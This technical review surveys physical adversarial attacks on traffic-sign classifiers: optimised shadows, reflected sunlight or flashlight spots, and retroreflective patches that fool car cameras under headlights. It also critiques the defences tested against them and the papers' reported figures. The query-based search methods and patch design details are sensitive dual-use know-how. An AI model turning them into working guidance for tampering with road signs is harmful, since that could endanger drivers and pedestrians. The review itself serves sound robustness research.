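The misread frames also have to share a label. If 60 of 100 frames are wrong but split evenly among three labels, each gets 20 votes and the correct label wins with 40. Zhong and colleagues therefore added a second stage to the search, in which the swarm runs again once a shadow produces a wrong label, to raise the model's confidence in that label. The attacker can't choose the label in advance, but the result is nearly as stable as if they had. In all five videos, one wrong label has a clear majority, so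 a vote would have returned the wrong sign.

*Attention-Aware Temporal Adversarial Shadows on Traffic Sign Sequences* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues, 2025) tested many more signs, but only digitally. The researchers set aside 15% of GTSRB's 30-frame sequences, each showing an approach to a sign, and searched for one shadow for each of these roughly 196 sequences that would make GTSRB-CNN misread the sign across the frames. With triangular shadows, the model misread at least 17 of the 30 frames in 84.2% of all test sequences, at least 27 in 64.2% and at least 29 in 52.3%. It read 97.3% of the clean test images correctly.

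A vote can still succeed with 17 wrong frames, because the 13 correct votes could outnumber those for any single wrong label. With 27 wrong frames, the correct label has at most three votes and almost certainly loses. On these figures, voting would fail for at least 64% of the signs, which supports the argument of Zhong and colleagues but is well below the five out of five in their videos.

However, the simulation doesn't match what a car would see. MohajerAnsari and colleagues crop each frame to the sign and resize it, then enlarge the shadow from 60% to 100% of its full size over the sequence. A shadow on a real sign covers the same share of the sign at any distance, so it should not grow after cropping. Their shadow has to work at many sizes, which may be harder than fooling the model with a shadow of fixed size.

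### Training on random shadows

Zhong and colleagues also tried to defend the models against their own attack by adding a shadow with a random shape and darkness to each training image. They did not use full adversarial training because running the swarm search on every image in every round would take too long.

Training with random shadows raised robustness, the share of images on which the attack fails, from about 2% to 41% on LISA and from 10% to 26% on GTSRB. Accuracy on clean images fell by less than 0.1 percentage points on both datasets. The attack also needed more queries, about 850 instead of 91 on LISA and 465 instead of 127 on GTSRB. This is still a poor defence against an attacker who searches for the worst shadow, since the attack succeeds on most signs. It may help more with ordinary shadows, which resemble the random ones in training, but the experiment didn't measure that.

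### Adding a threshold map

A shadow changes a letter's brightness but not its position. The defence in *Shadows Aren't So Dangerous After All* (Wang, Mayor and colleagues, 2022) relies on this. It adds a fourth channel, a black-and-white map of the sign, to the red, green and blue channels that the classifier receives.

One version uses an adaptive threshold. It compares each pixel with a weighted average of the 3 × 3 block around it and turns the pixel white if it is brighter than the average, or black if it isn't. Suppose a letter pixel has a brightness of 80 and the darker paint next to it pulls the average down to 50, so the pixel becomes white. If a shadow cuts all the light to a fifth, the pixel drops to 16 and the average to 10, so the pixel stays white. The map changes mainly along the edge of the shadow, where a block contains both lit and shaded pixels. A single threshold for the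 whole image would turn everything in a dark shadow black.

The other version uses an edge map, which marks where brightness changes sharply. The same cut-offs apply to the whole image, so Wang and colleagues expected this version to work less well with dark shadows.

They trained the classifier on four versions of the dataset, with and without random shadows and with and without small rotations, shears and shifts. Then they ran the attack code of Zhong and colleagues against it. These are the shares of GTSRB images on which the attack failed:

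| Defence | Dark shadow (20% of lightness kept) | Average shadow (43%) | Faint shadow (70%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.63% | 9.53% | 33.27% |
| Random-shadow training | 15.89% | 28.38% | 55.30% |
| Threshold map | 73.82% | 76.63% | 78.57% |
| Edge map | 75.41% | 78.02% | 85.46% |

As expected, the edge map lost more points than the threshold map between the faintest and darkest shadows (about ten, compared with about five), but it still scored higher at every shadow strength. Accuracy on clean images was about 98%, roughly one point below the undefended model.

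The map may not account for all of this large improvement, because the training also used more varied images than the simpler defence did, and the table can't separate the two effects. In a later workshop version of the paper, Wang and colleagues compare the maps with adversarial training alone, using an attack called FGSM that adds faint noise to every pixel. Adversarial training alone raised robustness from 37.40% to 85.31%, and the maps added another five or six points. (The caption calls these attack success rates, but they rise with each defence, so they must be the opposite.) The maps may contribute more against shadows, which are a different kind of change, but nobody has published the figure needed to tell.

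Wang and colleagues also claim that their defence makes the attack need more queries, with 355 for the threshold map and 456 for the edge map, compared with 126 for random-shadow training. The comparison is wrong because their figures for random-shadow training are those Zhong and colleagues reported for the undefended model, copied with the decimals cut off and two digits swapped in one entry. The correct number for random-shadow training is 465, so neither map makes the attack need more queries than the older defence did.

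They also did not test an attacker who knows about the map and designs an attack around it. The search queried the defended model and could use its scores, but the method was otherwise unchanged. An informed attacker could look for shadows whose edges run along the strokes of a digit, where they would alter the map most. The attacker could also use shapes with more sides, which already worked better against the undefended model.

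An attacker with access to the model's internals can also work around the map's hard switch between black and white. The switch has no useful slope, which blocks the usual calculation of the most damaging change, an effect known as gradient masking that Wang and colleagues acknowledge. But an attacker can replace the switch with a smooth approximation and calculate the slope from that. Wang and colleagues argue that the defence also holds against attacks that need no slope, but they include the Carlini-Wagner attack among these, and it does use slopes. The threshold model resisted that attack on only 23.15% of images and the edge model on 20.36%.

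At 78% robustness, a shadow found by search still fools the classifier on more than one sign in five. Wang and colleagues call this insufficient for a critical task such as sign recognition and describe their work as a starting point. They report robustness figures only for GTSRB, using simulated shadows. Other researchers have since proposed a defence that uses past images.

### Comparisons on other models

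Results on two small classifiers may not apply to other designs. In *Traffic Sign Recognition Under Visual Perturbations*, Khan, Choi and colleagues (2025) compared simulated shadows, local patches of light and simulated obstructions on two sets of sign images, GTSRB and PTSD. They attacked both classifiers built for traffic signs and general-purpose convolutional networks, the standard type of image classifier. All three attacks had high success rates. Networks with a spatial transformer were the most resistant, especially to shadows and light patches.

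A spatial transformer is a component that learns to shift, rotate and scale an image before the rest of the network classifies it. It is designed to correct position and angle, not lighting, so its advantage here is a little surprising. It may help by enlarging the part of the sign that matters most, so that a shadow elsewhere has less influence. Khan and colleagues also recommend training on altered images and guiding defences by measuring which image features matter most. They made all their changes to image files, so their ranking of models might not hold for real shadows, real light or a real object in front of a sign.

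MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé (2026), in *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles*, tested how well shadow attacks transfer between models. They optimised digital shadows against the older LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN, then tried them on four newer models, two convolutional networks and two transformers. The newer models read 96% to 99.5% of clean GTSRB images correctly but only 56.7% to 71.1% of the shaded ones. On LISA, accuracy fell from about 99% to between 58.4% and 61.6%. A shadow made for one model therefore fools another on roughly 30% to 40% of signs, which is far below the 90% or more that a direct search achieves but still high for an attacker who never queried the target.

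Common methods of cleaning up images made recognition worse. Median filtering, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, lowered the four networks' accuracy on shaded GTSRB images by 6 to 13 points. Such filters remove fine noise, but a shadow is large and smooth, so they blur the sign and leave the shadow in place.

MohajerAnsari and colleagues observed that VLMs resist attacks they have not seen before, which led them to propose a different kind of training. During training, the classifier also learns to match its image features to written descriptions of each sign, including its shape, colours and symbols. The finished model does not need the text, so it runs as fast as before. Accuracy on shaded images rose by 3.3 to 12.5 points on GTSRB and by 4.5 to 10.2 on LISA. When they replaced the descriptions with irrelevant content for one of the networks, accuracy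 on shaded images fell by 6.4 points, which suggests that the meaning of the text matters and not just the extra training signal.

With this training, all four networks reached 99.99% accuracy on clean GTSRB images, although they had started as much as 3.5 points apart. Such uniform results need an independent check. The best network still misread about a quarter of the shaded German signs, even though those shadows had been optimised for a different model. MohajerAnsari and colleagues leave attacks aimed directly at the defended network to future work, and their one physical test used printed patches rather than shadows.

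## Sunlight and flashlight spots on traffic signs

Hsiao, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Natural Light Can Also Be Dangerous*, attacked traffic sign classifiers by brightening part of a sign with a round spot of light. On image files, a search limited to 120 queries made classifiers misread between 60.9% and 98.8% of the signs, depending on the dataset, the classifier and whether the picture was bright or dark. They also tried the attack on four real signs, using a mirror to reflect sunlight by day and a flashlight at night. The classifier misread all four signs under both kinds of light.

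*RFLA* (Wang, 2023) had already used reflected sunlight as an attack. It built patches of light in various shapes from points on a circle, varied their colour and transparency, and searched for the best one with particle swarm optimisation. Hsiao and colleagues added a learned simulation of light, a gradient-based search, and the claim that such misreadings can happen without an attacker.

### Why brightening is not shading in reverse

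Zhong and colleagues model a shadow by multiplying the lightness of each shaded pixel by a factor and leaving its two colour values unchanged. A factor above 1 should produce a bright spot. Hsiao and colleagues compared such a spot with a photograph of real light on a sign and found that, in the simulated version, the red areas did not change in saturation as they do under real light and the black areas showed no reflections.

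On this colour scale, lightness and colour values both grow roughly with the cube root of the light, so doubling the light on red paint should raise its colour values by about 26%, for example from 50 to 63. If the simulation raises only the lightness, the colour values stay at 50 and the paint turns pale instead of more vivid.

Gloss causes the error in black. A shiny surface reflects some of the light before the paint can absorb it, which adds the same amount of light to every colour. Suppose a black digit reflects 1% of the light, a white background reflects 80%, and gloss adds 4 percentage points to both. The digit's lightness triples, from about 9 to 27, while the background's rises only from 92 to 93, so no single factor can produce both changes.

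### Learning the effect from pairs of pictures

Instead of writing a better formula, Hsiao and colleagues trained a neural network, which they call a generator, to imitate the light. It receives the unlit picture and a map of the spot, which holds a 1 for every lit pixel and a 0 for every other. It returns a change for each pixel:

simulated picture = unlit picture + generator(unlit picture, spot map)

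In training, they compare the generator's output with a picture of the same sign under the light and average the squared difference over all pixels. A brightness error of 10 in one pixel adds 100 to the sum, while an error of 2 adds only 4, so training mostly corrects the large errors first. The generator takes both the sign and the spot as input, so it can learn different effects for red and black paint.

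The researchers made the lit pictures for the digital tests by editing images, not by using real light. They chose four pictures of each sign type in GTSRB and LISA and adjusted the colour values by hand, differently for each picture, until the lit area looked natural. They then placed spots of this kind at random positions and in random sizes. All the digital success rates therefore depend on a generator that learned from the researchers' judgement of how light looks on a sign.

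For the physical tests they used real light. They filmed each scene twice, with and without the spot, and marked a pixel as lit if its colour differed enough between the two videos. Black lettering changed so little that it fell below the threshold, and they had to smooth the map to include it. (The reflections on black are evidently faint in some scenes.)

There is some evidence that the hand-edited pictures were a fair imitation of real light. When the group trained the generator on them first and then adapted it to real signs, it imitated real light better than it did without that first step. The edited pictures did not help under meta-learning, a different training method, while pictures of real light helped under both methods.

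### Finding the slope by nudging the spot

Three numbers describe a round spot, two for its centre and one for its radius. The attacker searches for the values that give the highest loss, which is the negative logarithm of the model's confidence in the correct label. The loss rises from 0.11 to 2.30 as that confidence falls from 0.90 to 0.10.

Zeroth-order optimisation, like the shadow search, needs only the model's confidence scores. It changes each number slightly, runs the model again and uses the change in confidence to estimate the slope.

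Here is one step with invented numbers. The spot on a stop sign has its centre 12 pixels from the left and 20 from the top, with a radius of 10:

| Spot | Confidence in "stop" | Loss | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting spot | 0.80 | 0.223 | |
| Centre one pixel to the right | 0.74 | 0.301 | +0.078 |
| Centre one pixel down | 0.83 | 0.186 | −0.037 |
| Radius one pixel larger | 0.78 | 0.248 | +0.025 |

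The loss rises if the spot moves right, falls if it moves down, and rises a little if it grows. The search scales these three changes into a single step of fixed length, here 3 pixels. That moves the spot 2.6 pixels right and 1.2 up, and adds 0.8 to its radius. The new spot is centred at (14.6, 18.8) and has a radius of 10.8. If the model's confidence with this spot is 0.55, the next step starts from it. Each step in this example takes four queries, so 120 queries allow about 30 steps.

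Zhong and colleagues had given up on estimating the slope of the loss for their shadows. Hsiao and colleagues plotted the loss for a spot of fixed size at every position on one photograph, and they take the resulting map as proof that a search can follow the slope. Where the slope is too small to follow, their search restarts from a new random spot. They repeat the whole process several times.

They also compared their search, zeroth-order optimisation, with the swarm and with the random restarts that Duan and colleagues used for laser beams. It starts with a slightly lower loss than both but ends with a higher one. This may not help an attacker much, because the group also found that extra queries can raise the loss without fooling the model on more signs. Once a wrong label has the highest score, lowering the confidence in the right one further makes no difference.

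### Results on image files

Hsiao and colleagues attacked two classifiers on each dataset. The first was the usual target, GTSRB-CNN or LISA-CNN. The second came from public code. Pavlitska, Müller and Zöllner (2024) also use this code in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines*, and describe the network as having a spatial transformer.

| Dataset and pictures | Classifier | Accuracy without the spot | Success, 120 queries | Success, 400 queries |
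|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB, day | GTSRB-CNN | 91.5% | 65.1% | 75.2% |
| GTSRB, day | Spatial transformer | 98.5% | 60.9% | 71.9% |
| GTSRB, night | GTSRB-CNN | 93.3% | 94.2% | 97.5% |
| GTSRB, night | Spatial transformer | 98.8% | 93.4% | 94.9% |
| LISA, day | LISA-CNN | 99.9% | 82.2% | 86.5% |
| LISA, day | Spatial transformer | 99.9% | 73.0% | 76.5% |
| LISA, night | LISA-CNN | 99.2% | 87.3% | 90.3% |
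| LISA, night | Spatial transformer | 99.2% | 98.8% | 99.2% |

The abstract gives a success rate "exceeding 70% across all digital datasets". This holds at 400 queries, but not at 120, the number the group recommends and uses in its later tests. Even at 320 queries, the success rate against the spatial transformer on German signs by day is 69.9%. The group says it chose 120 because success levels off after that in almost every case. This is true at night, but on German signs by day the attack gains another 10 or 11 points against both classifiers between 120 and 400 queries.

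The group classified pictures by average lightness on a scale from 0 to 100, calling those between 10 and 30 "night" and those above 60 "day", so a sign in deep shade at noon could count as a night picture. They left out pictures below 10 because the models are unsure of them anyway, which makes them easy targets. This exclusion is fair and, if anything, lowers the success rate. They also left out pictures between 30 and 60, where they could not tell a white sign in the dark from a dark sign in daylight. The results therefore probably don't cover many pictures taken under an overcast sky.

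On German signs, the attack's success rate is about 30 points higher at night than by day. Hsiao and colleagues say that LISA doesn't show this trend, and suggest that its many night pictures have made the models more robust in the dark. Their results support this for only one of the two classifiers. The success rate rises from 82.2% by day to 87.3% at night on LISA-CNN, but from 73.0% to 98.8% on the spatial transformer, an increase of almost 26 points with the same training data.

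A simpler explanation is contrast. In a bright picture, the white parts of a sign are already close to the maximum brightness the camera can record, so a spot can add little to them. In a dark picture, the same spot can make the area it hits several times brighter, leaving a sharp circle on the sign. This would affect both datasets, though it does not explain why LISA-CNN gained so little.

The main results do not specify whether signs that the model misread before the attack count as successes. The test of different spot shapes used 100 pictures from each dataset, but some of its success rates, such as 81.3% and 63.2%, are impossible with 100 pictures. They fit 96 German and 95 American pictures, so the researchers probably excluded the four or five that the model had already misread. If they did not do the same in the main test, excluding those pictures would lower the most affected figure,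 65.1% for GTSRB-CNN by day, to about 62%.

### Circles and other shapes

The shape test gave every shape the same 120 queries:

| Shape of spot | GTSRB success | LISA success |
|---|---|---|
| Circle | 81.3% | 63.2% |
| Ellipse | 82.3% | 50.5% |
| Triangle | 68.8% | 29.5% |
| Four-sided | 78.1% | 40.0% |
| Five-sided | 79.2% | 43.1% |

Hsiao and colleagues conclude that the circle is the best choice. It is also much quicker to compute (about 7 seconds per sign, compared with 29 to 87 for the others), so they use it everywhere else. They suggest that it works well partly because perfect circles are rare in the training images. This is unlikely to be the main reason, since the circle worked better on German signs, a large share of which are round, than on American signs, few of which are round.

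The number of queries is probably more important. Every circle is also an ellipse, so the best ellipse must be at least as damaging as the best circle. The ellipse scored almost 13 points lower on LISA only because the search did not find the best one within 120 queries. An ellipse has five numbers to adjust instead of three, so each estimate of the slope takes more queries, which allows fewer steps. The test is therefore better evidence of which shape an attacker can optimise quickly than of which shape a classifier handles worst.

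### Four signs on a campus

For the physical test, Hsiao and colleagues used four traffic signs on their university campus in Taiwan. By day they reflected sunlight onto each sign with a round mirror, and at night they lit the same signs with a flashlight. The classifier misread all four signs both times. It classified a "general caution" sign as "right-of-way at the next intersection" with 62% confidence by day and 99% at night. Both names are sign types in GTSRB, so the classifier was apparently trained on German signs and tested on Taiwanese ones, which may have made it easier to fool.

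The real photographs looked much like the simulated ones, which is good evidence that the generator can predict the effect of real light after adaptation. But the adaptation took a good deal of work, since the group first filmed 20 seconds of video of each sign with the light already on it and tuned the generator on that footage. The test therefore shows that the method works on a sign the attacker has already lit and filmed in the same surroundings, not that someone could work out a spot at home and apply it to an unfamiliar sign. The paper's conclusion calls the attack "a simple strategy that can be executed by anyone", but that description fits only pointing the flashlight, not searching for where to point it.

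Four signs are also too few to estimate a success rate. If the attack worked on only half of all signs, it would still succeed on all four one time in 16. The night test adds less evidence than it seems to because it used the same four signs.

The evidence is also weaker than for shadows, which Zhong and colleagues filmed with a moving camera. Hsiao and colleagues show individual photographs, so it is unclear whether the wrong label would last as a car approaches. Their test also left out the detection step.

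Hsiao and colleagues describe the lit signs as unsuspicious, though they did not ask any observers. That description is probably accurate for a patch of reflected sunlight during the day, but they concede that the spot is more noticeable at night, when the attack works best.

### Can it happen without an attacker?

Hsiao and colleagues open their paper with a car that misreads a dimly lit stop sign at night because of reflections from its own headlights. They say sunlight reflected from a building could have the same effect, so a car could misread a sign even without an attacker.

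Their experiments suggest this is possible in principle, since a spot of plain white light can be enough. But they do not measure how often it happens, because a computer search or a researcher with a mirror or flashlight placed every spot.

An attack can succeed far more often than a single random spot would. If only 1% of possible spots on a typical sign fool the classifier, an attacker who tries 120 at random still has a 70% chance of finding at least one that works (1 − 0.99^120). A search that follows the slope could reach 70% with even fewer harmful spots. Natural failures also require a stray reflection to land on the sign, so they could be very rare, or fairly common if harmful spots cover a third of the sign. The loss map of one photograph can't settle this. The group could have tested random spots on the whole dataset and reported the error rate, which would show how often such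 spots fool the classifier, but not how often reflections land on signs.

The headlight scenario seems the less likely of the two. Headlights illuminate the whole sign fairly evenly, and Gnanasambandam and colleagues note that most classifiers cope with a uniform increase in brightness. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) cites a regulation, ECE R112, that limits headlights to about 22 lux at a distance of nine metres and a height of two metres, where signs usually hang. This is less than a twentieth of the light in an office. It can still make a sign bright in the dark, but the flashlight test cannot replace a test with headlights.

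Windows are a better candidate because they reflect bright, hard-edged patches of sunlight onto streets and walls. These patches move with the sun, so one would cover the wrong part of a sign only for a while, but every car that passed during that time would encounter it.

Ordinary changes in overall brightness can also cause errors. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a test on the ten largest sign types in GTSRB, split into dark and bright pictures. Standard classifiers reached about 50% accuracy across that split, and training with simulated changes in brightness raised this by 10 to 20 points. The test involved no attacker, so it is evidence of natural failures. However, the classifiers seem to have learned only from dark pictures, which is a harsher test than a model in a car would face, and the pictures differed in overall brightness rather than having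 a spot of light on the sign.

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how often sunlight alone causes a vision system to misread traffic signs. This would require filming many signs over weeks, picking out the frames where a natural patch of light falls on the sign, and comparing their error rate with that of other frames of the same signs. Sun glare in the camera lens is a separate problem, for which a dataset exists.

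### How much depends on the usual classifiers

Pavlitska and colleagues list the natural-light attack among recent work that still relies on LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN. They suspected that these networks and the spatial transformer are unusually easy to fool, so they trained all three, along with five general-purpose networks, on both datasets. They then attacked each network with patterns on the face of the sign, not with light. One version of the pattern was meant to pass for dirt or graffiti, and the other was plainly visible.

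Their results support the suspicion. When they used the less visible pattern to try to make an American stop sign read as a speed limit of 45, the three usual networks gave that wrong label with roughly 80% to 95% confidence. Three of the general-purpose networks gave the same label with only 31% to 47% confidence, and the other two, MobileNetV2 and ShuffleNetV2, resisted both versions of the pattern. On German signs, attacks that worked on the usual networks often failed on the general-purpose ones. The group recommends testing new attacks on a broader range of models.

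The size of the networks does not explain these results. GTSRB-CNN has about 16.6 million parameters in this version, more than any of the five general-purpose networks, while ShuffleNetV2 has only 2.3 million. The training data may matter as much as the design. In a second test, Pavlitska and colleagues printed the altered stop signs, pinned them to a wall and moved a camera towards them. The LISA-CNN design gave the attacker's label in 100% of cases when trained on American signs, and in 1.7% when trained on German ones (39% with the visible pattern). They think the difference arises because the American dataset is smaller.

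Their evidence is also limited, since the digital comparison covers only a stop sign and a speed limit 30 sign, and it may not apply to light attacks. They used each network's internals to shape a pattern pixel by pixel, and such a pattern can exploit quirks of one network. A round spot is much cruder, so if it works at all, it might work on many networks for the same reason.

The closest thing to a replication points that way. For their 2026 work on training with sign descriptions, MohajerAnsari and colleagues also made natural-light images against GTSRB-CNN and LISA-CNN, then showed them to four general-purpose networks that had learned only from ordinary pictures. This is how many they read correctly:

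| Network | GTSRB, clean | GTSRB, with light | LISA, clean | LISA, with light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 96.0% | 75.8% | 99.3% | 48.4% |
| ResNet-34 | 96.1% | 73.8% | 98.6% | 42.3% |
| Swin-T | 99.5% | 75.6% | 98.7% | 40.8% |
| ViT-B/16 | 99.0% | 71.1% | 98.9% | 43.3% |

On LISA, light designed to fool another network also fooled these models on more than half of the signs, and shadows made in the same way fooled them on about 40%. On GTSRB, the light did less damage than the shadows. The weakness therefore extends well beyond the classifiers that researchers usually attack, although the drop of 20 to 28 points on GTSRB's German signs is much smaller than the success rates of a direct search on GTSRB-CNN.

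Khan and colleagues found networks with a spatial transformer the most resistant to light patches. The results of Hsiao and colleagues agree only by day, when their network with a spatial transformer was 4 to 9 points harder to fool than their other network. At night on LISA, it was more than 11 points easier to fool.

None of this later work shone real light on a real sign. The test on four signs in Taiwan is still the only physical evidence for this attack, and no independent group seems to have repeated it.

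### Training on lit signs

Hsiao and colleagues tested four defences on the day pictures, with 120 queries per sign. Three of them clean up the picture before the classifier sees it. JPEG compression discards fine detail, random resizing and padding shifts the pixels around, and a purifier is a separate network trained to remove adversarial noise. The fourth is adversarial training with spots from their own generator. The table gives the attack success rate, so lower is better:

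| Classifier | No defence | JPEG | Resizing and padding | Purifier | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB-CNN | 65% | 61% | 67% | 68% | 18% |
| Spatial transformer, GTSRB | 61% | 66% | 63% | 64% | 17% |
| LISA-CNN | 82% | 76% | 76% | 78% | 21% |
| Spatial transformer, LISA | 73% | 68% | 77% | 77% | 12% |

Cleaning the picture changed the success rate by 6 points at most, and it made the attack more successful in seven of the twelve cases. Such methods had the same weakness against shadows. MohajerAnsari and colleagues later tried two of the three methods on their own lit images, with similar results. JPEG compression changed accuracy by −4.6 to +1.7 points, and random resizing and padding lowered it for all four networks on both datasets, by up to 12 points. Their own method, training with written descriptions of the signs, raised accuracy in every case, by 1 to 13 points.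 Even then, their best network read only about 55% of the lit American signs correctly.

Adversarial training did far better, though a search still fooled the classifier on between one in eight and one in five signs. The table covers only bright pictures, so it doesn't show whether the defence works in the dark, where the undefended classifiers failed on 87% to 99% of the signs. The group also doesn't report how well the adversarially trained models read ordinary signs, which makes the defence hard to judge.

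Adversarial training can make a classifier much less accurate on clean signs. In *Toward Inherently Robust VLMs Against Visual Perception Attacks* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues, 2025), it raised one classifier's accuracy on shaded German signs from 56% to 69% but lowered its accuracy on clean ones from 95% to 74%. For a second classifier, accuracy rose from 23% to 60% on shaded signs and fell from 96% to 68% on clean ones. A car encounters many more clean signs than attacked ones, so either model would make more mistakes in normal traffic than before. These models had not trained on shadows, however, and when Zhong and colleagues trained directly on random shadows, accuracy on clean signs fell by less than 0.1 points. Training on spots of light could have a similarly small effect.

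The same generator also made the training and test spots, and all of them were round. A round beam makes an ellipse when it hits a sign at an angle, and a reflection from a window can have almost any outline. Hsiao and colleagues had code for ellipses and polygons from their shape test, but they did not try those shapes on the trained models.

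## Light that drivers do not notice, and tests on production cars

Some attacks use light that only the camera records, or that drivers are likely to take for an ordinary reflection. In *Trapped by Their Own Light*, Tsuruoka, Sato and colleagues (2025) stuck patches of reflective sheeting on signs. The patches match the sign's colours by day and light up in the headlights of an approaching car. One patched Japanese speed limit sign made sign recognition fail in 60% of runs on one 2024 car and 75% on another. Printed patches had rarely worked when another group tested them against four production cars.

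### Why a matching patch lights up

Matt paint scatters light in all directions, so only a little of a headlight beam gets back to the car. Retroreflective sheeting uses tiny glass beads or prisms to return most of the beam towards the lamp in a narrow cone. A coloured film on top gives the sheet its daytime colour. Road signs commonly use this sheeting so that drivers can read them at night.

Standards rate a sheet by its coefficient of retroreflection R′, the brightness of the surface divided by the light that falls on it. Tsuruoka and colleagues convert this into a ratio r, which compares the sheet with a perfectly white matt surface under the same light:

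r = π × R′ ÷ (cos β × cos ν)

Here β is the angle at which the light arrives, and ν is the angle from which the camera views the sheet. When the light and the camera are both head-on to the sheet, both cosines are 1, so a white sheet with a coefficient of 300 looks about 940 times as bright as white matt paint.

Red sheeting returns less light, but still enough to overload a camera. On a scale from 0 to 255, the brightest red sheet in the study measured 94 for red, 36 for green and 18 for blue in daytime light. Under headlights it measured 255, 255 and 254, which is white. The film absorbs most of the green and blue light, but the small share it lets through drives those values to or near the maximum too. In the camera image, an area of a stop sign that is red by day then appears as a white block.

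The driver, sitting behind the headlights, also sees the patch light up, although most people outside the narrow cone do not. But human eyes cope with a wider range of brightness than many cameras. Drivers also expect signs to shine in their headlights, and can recognise a stop sign by its shape and word even if part of it is too bright, whereas a model may depend heavily on the part the patch covers.

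The attack needs contrast between the patch and the rest of the sign. If the sign's face is retroreflective, it lights up too, and a patch of similar sheeting should hardly stand out. The results may therefore depend on how reflective the test signs were, and a new road sign could be harder to attack than a worn one.

### Choosing a patch in simulation

The researchers used Blender, a 3D graphics program, to search for patches. Blender has no built-in retroreflection, so they gave each patch an imaginary surface that always faces the incoming light and reflects it straight back to the lamp, as an ordinary mirror would. They set the strength, tint and blur of the reflection using data sheets and photographs of real retroreflective sheeting.

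For each candidate patch, the program renders the sign by day and under headlights, and the search looks for the lowest score:

score = confidence in the correct sign at night − confidence in the correct sign by day

A patch that lowers the model's confidence to 0.10 at night but also to 0.60 by day scores −0.50. One that gives 0.25 at night and 0.95 by day scores −0.70 and ranks higher, because the model still recognizes the sign normally in daylight. The black-box search sorts the patches it has tried into better and worse ones, then draws new candidates that resemble the better ones. It averages the scores over random changes in lighting and camera angle.

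This table compares optimised patches with 100 patches of random size and position, for the larger of two size limits. The success rates count every sign that the model missed or misread, without excluding errors it would have made anyway:

| Sign | Model (training images) | Random patch | Optimised patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Faster R-CNN detector (ARTS) | 3% | 90% |
| Stop | Faster R-CNN detector (Mapillary) | 0% | 0% |
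| Stop | YOLOv5 detector (ARTS) | 8% | 90% |
| Stop | YOLOv5 detector (COCO) | 0% | 68% |
| Stop | Classifier (ARTS) | 5% | 99% |
| Stop | Classifier (GTSRB) | 19% | 100% |
| 65 mph | Faster R-CNN detector (ARTS) | 0% | 100% |
| 65 mph | Faster R-CNN detector (Mapillary) | 2% | 80% |
| 65 mph | Classifier (ARTS) | 2% | 100% |
| 65 mph | Classifier (LISA) | 23% | 100% |

ARTS and Mapillary are collections of road sign images, while COCO is a general collection whose only traffic sign is the stop sign. Unlike the experiments with sunlight and flashlight spots, this one included random patches for comparison. Bright patches in random places fooled these models on at most 23% of attempts and often on none, so most of the attack's success comes from the search.

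The stop sign attack failed completely on the Mapillary detector, which was trained to recognise only two types of sign. Tsuruoka and colleagues suggest that this made its representation of stop signs more robust. Having fewer possible wrong labels may also have helped. Patches optimised for one of the two detectors trained on ARTS fooled the other on 55% of stop signs and on all the 65 mph signs.

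### Real signs in real headlights

For the first outdoor tests, the researchers put a camera and a headlight on a cart 15 metres from each sign. Their models read both signs correctly in every image when there were no patches, but failed in every image with patches once it was dark enough.

How dark it must be for the attack to work depends on the sign. The stop sign attack succeeded on 41.5% of images at 1,170 lux, 85.9% at 900 lux and 100% at 530 lux, the light level about ten minutes before sunset. The success rate for the 65 mph sign stayed above 90% at up to 4,000 lux. These levels are all far below the roughly 18,000 lux of a sunny day, so this attack, like the flashlight spots, works best at dusk and at night. Tsuruoka and colleagues also list overcast weather as suitable, at about 100 lux, but only a very dark overcast day is that dim. An ordinary overcast day is usually above 1,000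 lux, which is too bright for the stop sign attack to work reliably.

The researchers then mounted the camera on the dashboard of a Toyota Yaris and drove towards the signs at 5, 15 and 25 km/h. They ran the video through their own models, not the car's system. The models failed on at least 96% of frames in every distance band between 50 and 15 metres from the 65 mph sign. On the stop sign, they failed on 87% to 100% of frames beyond 35 metres, but only 28% to 78% between 15 and 20 metres. The paper's headline figure of at least 93.4% beyond 35 metres holds at 5 km/h, but the classifier's error rate fell below 90% at 25 km/h.

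The narrow cone of reflected light could explain why the stop sign attack weakens as the car gets closer. Seen from the sign, a camera half a metre above the headlight is 0.6 degrees away from it at 50 metres but 1.9 degrees away at 15 metres, where it may lie outside the brightest part of the cone. A separate test supports this for the stop sign classifier. Raising the camera by 25 cm at 15 metres cut the attack's success rate to 45%, and raising it by 50 cm or moving it 25 cm sideways cut the rate to zero. However, the attack on the 65 mph sign succeeded every time in these positions, and the stop sign detector still failed on at least 96% of images.

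A correct reading at close range helps less at higher speeds. With 1.5 seconds to react and firm braking, a car needs about 14 metres to stop from 25 km/h and about 35 metres from 50 km/h. At 50 km/h, a system that first reads the stop sign correctly at 20 metres does so too late to stop in time.

### What 37 raters noticed

To find out whether people notice the patches, the researchers recruited 50 people online and excluded the answers of 13, most of whom had failed an attention check. Each remaining person rated 60 images of stop signs from 1 (very natural) to 5 (very unnatural). The images showed the signs by day and night, from a driver's and a pedestrian's position, at 10, 15 and 20 metres.

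Unmodified signs averaged 1.81, compared with 1.94 and 2.04 for signs with the two retroreflective designs and 3.69 and 4.19 for signs with two earlier sticker attacks. Most of these differences are too large to be due to chance, and they show that a plain patch in the sign's own colour looks more natural than conspicuous stickers.

But the overall average combines day and night, and the patch shines only at night. In the night image from the driver's position at 20 metres, the two retroreflective designs scored 2.21 and 2.82, compared with 1.76 for the unmodified sign. One of the sticker attacks scored 1.94 because its stickers were almost invisible in the dark, while the reflective patch was still bright. This image is the closest the study comes to the conditions in which the attack works best, at night and from more than 35 metres away.

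A computer screen also can't reproduce the brightness of a reflection on a dark road, and the photograph has lost detail in areas too bright for the camera to record. The attention check may have affected the scores too, because it asked people to identify unnatural elements in an unmodified sign. Excluding those who found some would leave raters who were more inclined to call signs natural. The ratings are good evidence that the patch is inconspicuous by day, but weaker evidence that a driver would not notice it at night.

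### Crossed polarising filters

The proposed defence, called DPR Shield, puts one polarising filter on the headlight and another on the camera. Light waves vibrate at right angles to their direction of travel, and headlight beams contain vibrations in every such direction. A polarising filter passes only the part that vibrates along its axis. If the light then reaches a second filter at an angle θ to the first, the share that passes is:

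share passed = cos² θ

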